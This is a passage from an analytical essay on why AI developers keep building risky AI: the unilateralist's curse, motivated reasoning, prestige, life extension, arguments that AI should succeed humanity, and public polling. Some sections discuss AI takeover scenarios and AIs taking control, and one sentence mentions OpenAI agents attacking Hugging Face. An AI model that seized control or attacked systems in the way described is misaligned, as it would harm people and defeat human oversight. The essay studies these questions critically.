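Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended an event at Harvard University, using a question adapted from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The researchers' median answer was 5%, while the audience's median before the event was between 40% and 60%. The question had changed slightly and AI had advanced since 2023, but people who choose to attend an event about AI risk are also likely to be unusually worried.

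Despite these differences, the figures suggest that low estimates of danger don't explain in general why AI leaders keep building. Amodei and Musk both gave estimates at or above the researchers' median of 10%, and the evidence about Amodei's past suggests that he means it. Altman's figure of about 2% is lower, but still far from negligible. If these leaders are too optimistic, they may be overestimating the benefits of AI or their own ability to make it safer.

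### The unilateralist's curse

Optimists can end up building AI even if the average person judges its danger correctly. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016), explains how. When any member of a group can take a step alone, whether it is taken depends on the member who is most optimistic about it.

Suppose that building some AI system is truly worth −1 to humanity, in whatever units we like. Each company estimates its value with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, and builds if its estimate is positive. A single company has to overestimate the value by more than one standard deviation, which happens 16% of the time. With *n* companies whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one builds is

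1 − 0.84ⁿ.

The chance that at least one company builds the system is 58% with five companies and 82% with ten. None of the companies is biased or careless, and all of them care only about humanity. A company that builds the system will, on average, estimate its value at about +0.5, so it will sincerely believe that it is doing good.

The result changes with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | One company | Five companies | Ten companies |
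|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 16% | 58% | 82% |
| Half of the variance in errors is shared | 16% | 41% | 54% |
| Building costs the company 1 | 2% | 11% | 21% |
| Building earns the company a private reward of 1 | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |
| They build only if their average estimate is positive | 16% | 1.3% | Under 0.1% |
| They use the average, but half of the variance is shared | 16% | 10% | 9% |

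Companies share errors when they read the same research and hire from the same universities. Shared errors make it less likely that one company will be unusually optimistic, but also make the companies' pooled judgement less useful. If they shared all their errors, the chance of building would be 16% however many companies there were, whether or not they consulted each other.

High entry costs help because fewer companies can build, and those that can need a better reason to do it. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, which is a real obstacle, but founders usually raise that money from investors, who expect a profit. Private rewards make building more likely, and if the reward is as large as the harm to humanity, at least one of five companies is almost certain to build.

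Bostrom and his colleagues argue that people in this position should give some weight to the judgement of others who could act but haven't. In the first example, a company that learned its four competitors had all decided against building could average their likely estimates with its own. It would usually get about −0.9, close to the truth. A company that cannot consult the others could require a higher estimate before building. If each of the five built only when its estimate was above 0.83, the chance of any of them building would fall back to 16%.

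The curse does not show that building AI is harmful. If the system were actually worth +1, a single company would wrongly hold back 16% of the time, while at least one of five would almost certainly build it. Having many independent companies helps find valuable projects that most people underrate. When any one member can block a project, the group is too cautious instead, because the most pessimistic member decides.

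The model probably fits the first companies in a field better than those that join later. When OpenAI's founders decided to compete with Google in 2015, they acted on a judgement that most others with the necessary money had not made. Once several companies are racing, the leaders of another may join because they fear their rivals, even if they think the technology is bad for humanity. The number of companies building AI is therefore weak evidence that building it is wise, because their leaders did not decide independently.

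### Who takes the job and who stays

Something similar happens when people choose where to work. Suppose frontier developers hired at random from the researchers in the 2024 survey, except that everyone who put the risk at 25% or more refused to work for them. Then 34% of their staff would put the risk at 10% or more, compared with 51% of the whole sample. Staff would seem less worried than the field as a whole, although nobody had changed their mind.

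Resignations by worried employees also lower the average level of worry among those who remain. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and, as Alexander recounts, risked losing $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, and later wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone.

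Selection can also bring in worried people. Nanda said he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work directly reduced the danger, according to SMARTmania. Anthropic attracts people, such as Coxon, who think other companies are less careful. A frontier developer may therefore employ both people who think the danger is small and people who think it is enormous, with fewer in between. The two groups might agree on the next task despite disagreeing completely about its eventual consequences.

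There is little direct evidence about which effect is larger. In the 2023 survey, the median estimates from industry and academia were both at least 5%, so AI Impacts found no sign that people in industry dismissed the danger. But most AI researchers in industry do not work for frontier developers. SMARTmania describes interviews with people who do, but these cannot settle the question either, because Palisade Research found the interviewees through its own contacts and a disproportionate share belonged to safety teams. It had published 12 of the 22 interviews.

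*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those who knew least about safety ideas were also the least worried. Learning about the dangers could make people more worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about them. Either way, most of a company's engineers could be technically excellent and still have barely thought about whether their work might create a rival.

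### When beliefs affect income and status

People also change their beliefs after they take a job. Motivated reasoning means judging evidence more favourably when it supports a conclusion one wants to be true. People who do this are not necessarily lying, and may not notice they are doing it.

Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*. Pairs of people negotiated over a lawsuit, with one playing an injured motorcyclist who was claiming $100,000 and the other playing the defendant. Before negotiating, both guessed how much a real judge had awarded based on the same evidence, with a bonus for accuracy. When people learned their roles before reading the evidence, the motorcyclists' guesses were about $18,500 higher than the defendants'. When they learned their roles afterwards, the gap was about $6,900. In the first group, 28% of pairs failed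 to settle, compared with 6% in the second.

The difference suggests that much of the bias arose while people were reading. A researcher who joins an AI company and then studies the evidence about extinction resembles the first group, while one who forms a view before applying is closer to the second.

Professional training does not remove the bias. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore describe an experiment with auditors at a large accounting firm. The auditors, who had no real money at stake, judged whether several ambiguous sets of accounts followed the rules. On average, they were 30% more likely to approve a company's accounts if they imagined that the company had hired them than if they imagined working for another company that did business with it.

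Unlike the auditors, builders of AI could die if they are wrong, which gives them a reason to be accurate. But fear can distort judgement. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), Jan Engelmann and colleagues asked people to identify visual patterns, some of which meant that they might receive an electric shock. People were worse at identifying the patterns linked to a shock, especially when the patterns were ambiguous. Evidence about extinction from AI is much more ambiguous than a pattern on a screen, and there are no past cases to check it against.

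False beliefs also do little harm to the person who holds them. If one company's decision to stop would add only two weeks to its founder's expected life, as in the earlier example, the founder loses very little by being wrong about whether to stop. The founder could lose billions of dollars, a reputation and most of their friends by admitting the mistake. Employees with valuable shares face the same choice with less at stake.

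None of these experiments involved employees of AI companies, and no published experiment seems to have done so. A 2025 survey offers a little indirect evidence. In it, 25% of researchers in the AI industry said that companies should be free to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public (Tech Brew, 2025). Academics who studied AI held views closer to the public's. The industry researchers' opinions suited their employers, but people with those opinions may have been more willing to join the industry.

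Some AI researchers have also acknowledged that their interests may bias their views. Bengio admitted that he had believed what suited his work, and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind advised viewers of the Palisade interviews to be suspicious of what she said because an AI company pays her. Both statements are more credible because they go against the speaker's interest, but two examples are too few to show how common the problem is.

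Critics of AI companies have incentives too. A safety researcher's salary and reputation may depend on other people taking the danger seriously, and someone who gave up a fortune to resign has a strong reason to believe that resigning was necessary. AI Impacts says it has little reason to please its funders because money for its surveys has been easy to find.

Leaders who publicly put the chance of disaster at 25% are not obviously deceiving themselves about the size of the danger. Motivated reasoning could more easily affect their beliefs about what would happen if they stopped, such as whether a rival would take their place and how much more careful they are than that rival. Those beliefs are harder to check than a model's behaviour, and they let a founder accept the danger and still keep the company. Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much of their problem is coordination,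 and that they could stop on their own.

Researchers could test for such bias by asking new employees to estimate the danger before they start work and again several years later, and comparing their answers with those of people who turned down similar jobs. If estimates fell mainly among those whose shares had become valuable, that would suggest motivated reasoning. If the two groups already disagreed with each other before anyone accepted a job, selection would be the better explanation.

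## Curiosity, prestige, longer life and the wish for a successor

Shares and salaries make AI work hard to give up, but so can a researcher's wish to solve the problem, to be the person who solved it, or to live long enough to benefit from the solution. A few people also think AI replacing humanity could be a good outcome, so they have less to fear from building it.

### Curiosity

In April 1954 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the effort to build the atomic bomb, testified before a board that was deciding whether to restore his security clearance. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002). He added that people argue about what to do with an invention only after they have made it work.

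Oppenheimer was talking about the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he and other government advisers had opposed a crash programme to build one, but in 1951 physicists found an elegant design, and his opposition faded. Curiosity may not be the only explanation, since a design that worked for the United States would also work for the Soviet Union. But one of the advisers' main objections had been the weapon's destructiveness, which the new design did not reduce.

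Geoffrey Hinton echoed the remark at a Royal Society meeting in London, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). When he told Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people, Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but that "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". His answer is good evidence of his motive, because he passed over more flattering reasons. However, he did not expect human-level AI before 2070, when he would have been over 120, so he was not saying that curiosity would outweigh a danger he expected to face himself.

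By the time Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, he thought it was improving alarmingly fast and had stopped paraphrasing Oppenheimer when people asked about his work, The San Juan Daily Star reported. The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton* adds that part of him regretted his life's work and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. He had moved from curiosity to this replacement argument, which he did not seem to find very convincing. His change of mind suggests that curiosity motivates researchers less when the danger seems close. But he was 75 and had already made his great discoveries, so he had less to lose by stopping than a researcher of 30 would.

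In the earlier test for a builder, *g* > *d* × *c*, curiosity adds to the gain *g*. The researcher enjoys that part of the gain during the work, before anyone knows whether the system is dangerous, and keeps it even if the product never sells. Fines and lower profits would therefore deter a curious researcher less than one who wanted money. Offering the curious researcher an equally interesting problem might work better, and some problems in AI safety are hard enough to be that interesting.

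Accepting lower pay to work on the most capable models, or losing interest once a system worked, would be evidence of curiosity. Curiosity is harder to detect in someone who also expects the discovery to help everyone. In 2015 Demis Hassabis described the mission of his company, DeepMind, as "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, use it to solve everything else." Someone who cared only about the puzzle would start with step one, and so would someone who cared only about curing diseases.

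### Prestige

Someone who wants prestige needs other people to notice their ability. Economists call an action a *signal* if it reveals a quality that others cannot see directly. It usually does so because people without that quality would find the action too difficult or expensive.

Suppose outsiders cannot tell excellent research teams from ordinary ones. An excellent team would have to spend 10 to build a record-breaking AI model, and an ordinary team would have to spend 40. If building the model wins recognition worth 25, only excellent teams will build it, so outsiders can tell that any team that does is excellent. Suppose each model also does harm worth 50 to other people and has no other benefits. An excellent team still gains 15 by building one. The feat wins recognition because it is difficult, so a harmful feat can earn as much recognition as a useful one.

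Signalling also penalises restraint, because outsiders cannot distinguish a team that could build the model but refuses from one that could not build it. Teams get little recognition for preventing an accident either, because nobody sees the accident that would have happened.

Prestige depends on rank, and a slowdown that affects every company equally doesn't change which one reaches a milestone first. A status-seeker therefore loses little from it, while a curious researcher has to wait longer for the answer. Pausing alone is much worse for the status-seeker, because someone else may take the credit.

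Governments can also want prestige. In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson lists it alongside military and economic gains as a reason for a nation to favour its own AI developers. The Apollo programme is a precedent, and Hassabis compared DeepMind to it.

There is little direct evidence that prestige motivates AI builders. Few people admit to wanting status, and because being first also attracts customers and investors, a company may race for the money. Spending heavily on a feat the company could not sell, or hurrying to announce a result days before a competitor, would be better evidence than rushing out a profitable product. Researchers could also ask staff at AI companies whether they would still want to work on a breakthrough if their names never appeared on it.

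Peers decide much of what wins status, so they can change it. Jacob Coxon's resignation drew attention, which shows that giving up AI work can bring recognition too. That attention fades as more people resign, though, whereas each more capable model sets a new record.

### A longer life for the builder

Noah Smith suggests that some AI builders may think AI will make them immortal if it does not kill them. He compares certain death in a few decades with a gamble with a 25% chance of death within one decade and a 25% chance of eternal life. Someone who cared only about themselves might take the gamble.

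Suppose nothing changes in the other 50% of cases. A founder with 30 years left to live would then gain expected years of life if "eternal" life lasted more than 50 years, while someone with 65 years left would need it to last more than 120. By this calculation, even most young people should accept the gamble if success would give them centuries of life.

Young people have a better option, however, because they can wait. Suppose AI would cure ageing for everyone alive when it succeeded, but would carry a 25% risk of killing everyone if companies built it now. Suppose also that 20 years of safety work would cut the risk to 5%. Using approximate American death rates for men, the chances of living to receive the cure are as follows:

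| Person | Chance of living 20 more years | Cure if AI comes now | Cure if AI comes in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 65 | 50% | 75% | 48% |
| Man in his early forties | 89% | 75% | 85% |
| Man of 20 | 97% | 75% | 92% |
| Someone due to be born in 30 years | Not applicable | 75% | 95% |

The 65-year-old man does best if companies build the AI now, and everyone else does better if they wait. For the person not yet born, the figures are the chance that humanity survives long enough for that person to be born.

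Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are in their early forties, so if they shared these assumptions, a selfish wish for a long life would be a reason to wait. But if 20 years of safety research would lower the risk only to 20%, waiting would cut their chance of receiving the cure from 75% to 71%, and they would do slightly better to build now. The man of 20 would still do better to wait. The wish for a long life is therefore a stronger reason to build now for older founders and for those who expect little from safety research.

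Amodei has written that once people live to 150, medicine may advance fast enough for most people now alive to live as long as they like, though biology may not allow it. This suggests he expects longer lives, but he wants them for everyone. Smith himself thinks the fear that someone worse will build AI motivates the companies more than immortality does.

Costly personal choices would be better evidence of the wish for a longer life. In 2015 Bostrom paid fees to Alcor, which would freeze his body after death in the hope that future technology could revive him. He clearly wanted to live longer, but he was also urging AI researchers to take the danger more seriously, so wanting a longer life does not settle how much risk someone will accept to get it.

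Age reduces a person's exposure to catastrophe as well. *Are We Doomed?* (Galchen, 2024) reports that Hinton, then 76, joked to a University of Chicago class that he had timed his life perfectly and would "die before the end". Most of his listeners were born in the twenty-first century. An old researcher who expects AI to arrive after his death has little to gain or lose from it personally, but Hinton spent his retirement warning other people about it.

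### AI as a descendant

On the successor view, it could be acceptable for AI to replace humanity, much as children replace their parents. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this comparison decades ago, writing of a "post-biological" world in which "the children of our minds" would flourish, as Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* recounts.

Robin Hanson argues that each generation's descendants have tended to become more capable than their living ancestors and to win most conflicts with them. Descendants' values have also changed, often against their ancestors' wishes, yet their ancestors made great sacrifices to help them prosper. Hanson expects this pattern to continue with AIs, which he considers literal descendants because they come from us and will inherit many of our features. To stop AIs from changing their values and taking control, he argues, living people would need more power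 over their descendants than any earlier generation has had.

Hanson concludes that most worries about AI are really worries about the future, which AI merely brings closer. For example, he thinks wages would eventually fall to subsistence level even without AI, once people found ways to increase the population faster. People could also gradually lose consciousness, without knowing it, as they altered their bodies and brains. In an interview with Info-Tech Research Group, Hanson said he did not need the future to share his values. He mainly wants it to contain many more lives that are about as happy or meaningful as most human lives have been.

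The speed of change matters more than this argument implies. If values change beyond recognition in ten years, almost everyone alive at the start has to live under the new ones, whereas nobody does if the change takes 300 years. Children also usually take over because their parents grow old, but a rival AI could take control from healthy people and kill them.

The comparison with children also depends on what AIs inherit. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a future with computer emulations of individual human brains, which would share most of a person's memories and feelings. Today's frontier models learn instead from large amounts of human writing. They inherit human language and knowledge, but may not inherit human feelings or concern for others.

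Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who shared the 2024 Turing Award, gave a different argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. Sutton thinks succession to AI or to technologically enhanced humans is inevitable, for four reasons:

1. No government or organisation can make humanity act as one.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
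3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. The most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

Even if all four are true, they do not show when the succession will happen, what the successors will be like, or whether anyone should hurry to build them. Sutton accepts that some versions would be worse than others. But he regards the creation of designed minds as one of the great stages in the history of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. He thinks people can choose to see AIs as offspring and take pride in them.

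Patel replied that kinship was not enough, because nobody would feel comfortable handing the future to the Nazis, who were human too. He suggested that people try to give AIs good values, as parents do with children, without planning everything the AIs will do. Sutton doubted that there were values everyone could agree on, though he said that society should want change to be voluntary.

### Conditions for a worthy successor

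Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who runs a podcast about what should follow humanity, wants AI developers to aim for what he calls a worthy successor, an intelligence so capable and wise that people would gladly let it, instead of humanity, decide the future of life. In 2025 he held a symposium on the idea for about 100 guests in San Francisco, and told a reporter that the event was not about AI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity", according to the Center for Genetics and Society.

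Faggella said that a successor must be conscious and able to keep developing and creating new kinds of experience. The philosopher David Chalmers told Smithsonian Magazine that a takeover by unconscious robots would be disastrous and bleak. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, so a developer could not currently show that its system met Faggella's requirement of consciousness.

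In *Robin Hanson*, an episode of Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, Hanson adds the requirement that a successor be adaptive, meaning roughly that it can survive and spread in a changing world. A successful virus is adaptive without being conscious or wise, and an AI system could be too. Competition might therefore select a successor that meets Hanson's requirement but not Faggella's.

Some people would transfer decisions to AI without replacing humanity. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs that can improve their values through reflection, once developers have aligned and thoroughly tested them. This proposal depends on solving problems that frontier developers say they have not solved, so it gives them no reason to build such systems before they know how to make them safe.

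Some people who hold the successor view also claim that advanced AIs would matter more than humans. Most philosophers hold that no being has higher moral standing than a human, but Schwitzgebel asks in *Superhuman Moral Standing* whether some future beings might. Even if they did, it would not follow that killing humans to make room for them was permissible. Most people think it is worse to kill a human than a dog, but they do not conclude that every dog should be replaced by another human.

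### Minds that nobody can shape

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares campaign against building superintelligence under current conditions. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they write that they care about minds of every kind and that humanity should build superintelligence someday. They object to building it before anyone can influence what it will value, and they do not reject the successor view out of loyalty to the human species.

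They argue that a superintelligence might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one might have no wish to fill the universe with other flourishing minds. If it wanted all the available resources for some other purpose, they say, it would prevent better civilisations from ever developing, including alien ones. People who hope for a future with many different kinds of minds therefore have a reason not to give control to the first superintelligence anyone builds.

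Soares illustrates this with an AI that fills galaxies with puppet shows. Every show is different, so the AI's work is complex, but no conscious audience watches and the AI feels nothing. Complexity and intelligence do not make such a universe valuable.

Yudkowsky and Soares are most open to challenge on how likely this is. They point out that most possible minds would not value a diverse universe, but a system that learns from human writing is not a random choice from all possible minds. Hanson could reply that such a system will inherit much of what people care about. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had also learned from human writing, so this inheritance does not ensure good conduct.

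A supporter of succession can see the value of waiting without settling this disagreement. Suppose a universe of flourishing AI minds would be worth ten times as much as one kept by humans, and a universe of unconscious machines nothing. If an AI built now had a 20% chance of leading to the flourishing minds, replacing humanity would have an expected value of 2, compared with 1 for keeping things as they are. If a century of research could raise the chance to 80%, waiting would be worth 8, minus a little for the chance of another disaster in the meantime. Someone who cares about the distant future and wants good successors therefore has a strong reason to support pacing, unless they think good values will appear without effort.

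### People who never agreed

People who hold the successor view see a transfer of control to AI as an inheritance, like a farmer handing her farm to her son. To them, "rival" is the wrong word because it suggests that humanity loses if the AI gains control. In the test *g* > *d* × *c*, the loss *c* from being replaced is small for them, and may even be a gain.

People who truly want AI to replace humanity are therefore not being stupid when they build it, because they are pursuing their own aims. But they could still be badly wrong about the facts. If they expected conscious, flourishing successors and produced unconscious machines, they would have failed by their own standards too.

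Their view does not make replacement by AI acceptable to everyone else. The farmer may give her son her own farm but not her neighbours'. People who want to go on living, or want their children to inherit the world, would lose that through a decision they had no part in. For them, replacement would be a negative externality, even if it pleased the AI's builders.

Sutton's own principle supports this objection. He told Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. A voluntary handover would have to leave people free to refuse it, but he had said in 2023 that "we should not resist" succession.

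### How many builders hold the view

Sutton, the best-documented example, has publicly defended succession for years. According to Lovely's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, he asked in a 2015 talk whether it would be so bad if AI killed everyone and humans were not the final form of intelligent life. He has since co-founded Oak Lab, an AI company that aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

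The evidence about Larry Page is weaker. It rests largely on Musk's testimony about the argument that led to OpenAI. Musk testified that Page called him a "specieist" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he also testified that Page thought human extinction would be fine if AI survived. Musk was suing OpenAI and had a reason to present its founding as a defence of humanity. Other accounts also attribute a belief in digital life to Page, but they are not statements by Page himself.

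Someone who compares AI to a child does not necessarily want it to be humanity's successor. Musk told the court that a superintelligent AI would be like a very smart child, whom parents eventually cannot control but can teach to be honest and good, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. His comparison is much the same as Sutton's, but he treats human extinction as a disaster.

Faggella said the guests at his San Francisco party included founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion, according to Tangermann, in *Perchance to Dream*. The guests did not necessarily agree with him, and such companies are much smaller than the leading frontier developers. Faggella also said that the big AI companies know the technology is likely to end humanity but do not talk about it. Their silence is not evidence that they want this to happen. At a later symposium in New York, Faggella told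 a speaker who wanted AI to remain a tool that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with the speaker.

Outside observers disagree about how many people in AI would welcome human extinction. The technology critic Jaron Lanier said he had met many who thought it would be good to wipe out humanity, according to Tech Policy Press, but he did not count or name them. In an October 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, David A. Price called such people "cheerful apocalyptics", as Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports. He considered theirs a niche position with some influential believers, according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. The documented statements fit Price's description better than Lanier's. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement on reducing the risk of extinction, and there is no good evidence that any of them would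 welcome it.

Belief in a successor could become more common as the danger becomes harder to ignore. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), argues that people find it painful to think about the risks of AI, so they may be drawn to ideas that present humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. For some builders, the belief may be a result of their work on AI rather than a reason they started it. This explanation would fit a researcher who adopted the view only after joining a frontier developer better than it fits Sutton, whose 2015 talk came long before the present boom.

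## Whether a culture or a species can be at fault

Someone who calls humanity a dumb species for building AI that could rival it is relying on a short argument:

1. A sensible species would not create its own rival.
2. Humanity is creating one.
3. So humanity is not a sensible species.

In VentureBeat's *Have we reached peak human?*, an AI researcher comes close to faulting a whole culture or species. The article argues that people would fear a superior alien intelligence on its way to Earth far more than they fear the superintelligences humans are building. It attributes the difference to a mistaken belief that developers are crafting AI to be human.

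The opening premise is too strong. A sensible species might create a rival if it expected enormous benefits, knew how to control the result, or wanted a successor. Developers can also test and change an AI system before they release it, which nobody could do with arriving aliens. A more plausible premise is that a sensible species would not create a rival as long as waiting could make the attempt much safer without giving up much.

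The other premise is about who is building this AI. Even if the frontier developers employed 100,000 people between them, that would be one person in 80,000, and most of the rest have had no say in whether it is built.

We know of no other species that has reached this point, so we can't judge how sensible humans are by comparison. If any intelligent species made up of competing groups would also build AI that could rival it, the fault lies in competition rather than in anything peculiar to humans. Calling humans stupid for building it therefore has to mean that they fall short of a standard they could have met.

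### Whether humanity decided anything

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups, such as companies and states, are agents in their own right. They say a group can be responsible for a choice if the choice matters morally, the group can understand and judge the options, and the group controls which one it takes. A company with a board usually meets all three conditions. Humanity faces a choice that matters and has plenty of evidence about it, but no body that acts for humanity controls the result, since even the United Nations can only pass resolutions about AI and has no power to close a data centre.

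Even a group that votes can reach a set of conclusions that none of its members would accept. Suppose three people agree that their country should ban an AI system only if the system is dangerous and a ban would work.

| Voter | Is it dangerous? | Would a ban work? | Should we ban it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

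All three people have consistent views. Ben opposes a ban because he expects the developers to move abroad, and Chloe opposes one because she thinks the system is safe. But the majority holds that the system is dangerous, that a ban would work and that there should be no ban. An outsider who saw only the last row might conclude that all three were foolish.

List presents the original version of this paradox, in which three judges decide a legal case. The paradox can also arise in a large, ordinary population. If 60% of people think AI is dangerous, 60% think a ban would work, and the two opinions are unrelated, only 36% will hold both and favour a ban.

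*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004) compares the paradox with Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns voting over three or more options. List and Pettit had proved a similar result for judgements. No rule can always give consistent answers if it accepts every consistent set of opinions, counts everyone equally and treats all propositions alike. A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of these conditions. For example, Ana, Ben and Chloe would ban the system if they voted only on the reasons, but not if they voted only on the ban, so whether they looked prudent or reckless would depend on the procedure.

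Philosophers disagree about whether the paradox reveals anything about group minds. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test and concludes that it does not. On this view, people expect less rationality from a majority vote than from a person, and the paradox is a lesson about designing institutions. That conclusion would help critics of the species argument, because a bad voting rule can be fixed by replacing it with a better one.

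Humanity's lack of a decision procedure does not fully excuse it. Strangers on a beach have no such procedure either, but we can blame them if they watch a swimmer drown whom they could have saved by forming a human chain. The comparison fits governments better than humanity as a whole, because eight billion people cannot organize themselves as easily as a group on a beach. The American and Chinese governments already have leaders, laws and diplomats, and could at least try to reach an agreement.

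### How far the public differs from the builders

Most Americans have wanted slower AI development for years. In 2023, 72% of American voters wanted to slow it down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the time that elite and popular opinion seemed to be diverging. In February 2026, 63% of adults said that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). After the resignations and warnings of September, 64% told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that AI was developing "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The last two surveys gave people different answer options, but their similar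 results suggest that the September alarm did not create the public's wish to slow down.

Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on how the question is worded. Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico in mid-September 2026, according to InternetUA. In the table below, that poll's American figures come from TheBlaze's *Poll* (2026), and its British and German figures come from Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. The Data for Progress result comes from Common Dreams, and YouGov's comes from Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*. The other three results come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation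 or prohibition of superhuman AI*.

| Pollster | Place and date | Question, in paraphrase | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US, September 2026 | Which of four options is closest to what American AI companies should do? | 30% stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Public First | Six countries, September 2026 | Is AI good enough now, so that development should pause to reduce risks, or should it continue for its benefits? | Pause: UK 51%, US 48%, Germany 45%. Continue: US 31% |
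| Data for Progress | US, September 2026 | Do you support a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute | US, June 2026 | Would you choose mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| Future of Life Institute | US, 2025 | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% only once it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
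| YouGov | UK, 2025 | Should the government ban "smarter-than-human" AI? | 60% favour a ban |

A ban polls well when it is the only proposal but badly against strict standards. The Public First question also combined two opinions, so someone who thought AI was not yet good enough but was too dangerous to continue had no suitable answer. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the issue and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. But almost no poll shows much support for leaving AI companies unregulated. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, they preferred standards by 78% to 8%.

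In that survey, mandatory standards beat every alternative in head-to-head comparisons, including a ban and no regulation. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner. American voters therefore seem to have a coherent collective preference, so the paradox of Ana, Ben and Chloe does not explain why they haven't got what they want.

AI researchers are more divided. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% preferred a faster global pace and 34% a slower one. Few surveys compare researchers' and the public's answers to the same question. One that does, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), covers only systems that have experiences of their own. It found that 66% of AI researchers disagreed with banning such systems, compared with 41% of the public. Neither survey reports separate results for people at frontier developers. The heads of those companies have moved closer to the public in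 their statements, but it is less clear that they have done so in their pace of development.

These polls also cast doubt on the claim that humans cannot take an abstract danger seriously. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI might threaten human survival. They may still care more about rents and wages when they vote, and telling a pollster about a concern requires no sacrifice. Some may see little point in doing more. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), most American adults expect superhuman AI to be built anyway.

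More than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans, according to Stanford figures cited in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*. The article cautions that optimism and fear can look identical from outside in a population that lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. The questions were also about AI in general, and a person can enjoy using a chatbot and still want a ban on superintelligence. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries that Gallup polled.

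Public attitudes do not predict which countries build the most capable AI. The United States and China both build it, although their publics feel very differently about AI. Europeans are roughly as wary as Americans, but according to Digi24 the European Union has almost no frontier developers, and France's Mistral is its strongest contender. Money, chips and engineers seem to matter more than public opinion. A cultural explanation is more promising if it concerns the few thousand people who fund, run and staff the AI companies.

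### Harmful norms that survive

Robin Hanson's theory of cultural drift explains how a society could acquire bad norms without anyone choosing them. He argues that the world once had thousands of small, poor cultures, and that war, famine and disease destroyed many whose norms worked badly. Trade and mass media have since merged most cultures into a few large, rich ones that rarely collapse. Norms now change quickly as people copy those they admire, but little removes the harmful ones. Hanson's main example is falling birth rates.

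A culture's norms can drift further from what works when selection is weak. Suppose the norms take a random step of about one unit each generation, and selection then removes a fixed share of their accumulated distance from what works. In the long run, they will typically be about 1.2 units away if selection removes half the distance, and about 5 units away if it removes only 2%. Without selection, the distance keeps growing and is typically 10 units after 100 generations.

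Hanson did not apply drift to AI when he described the theory, but it could explain why people admire daring inventors even when the invention endangers them. Incentives alone would lead people to take risks that bring rewards, but under drift they would also admire and imitate risk-taking that brings none.

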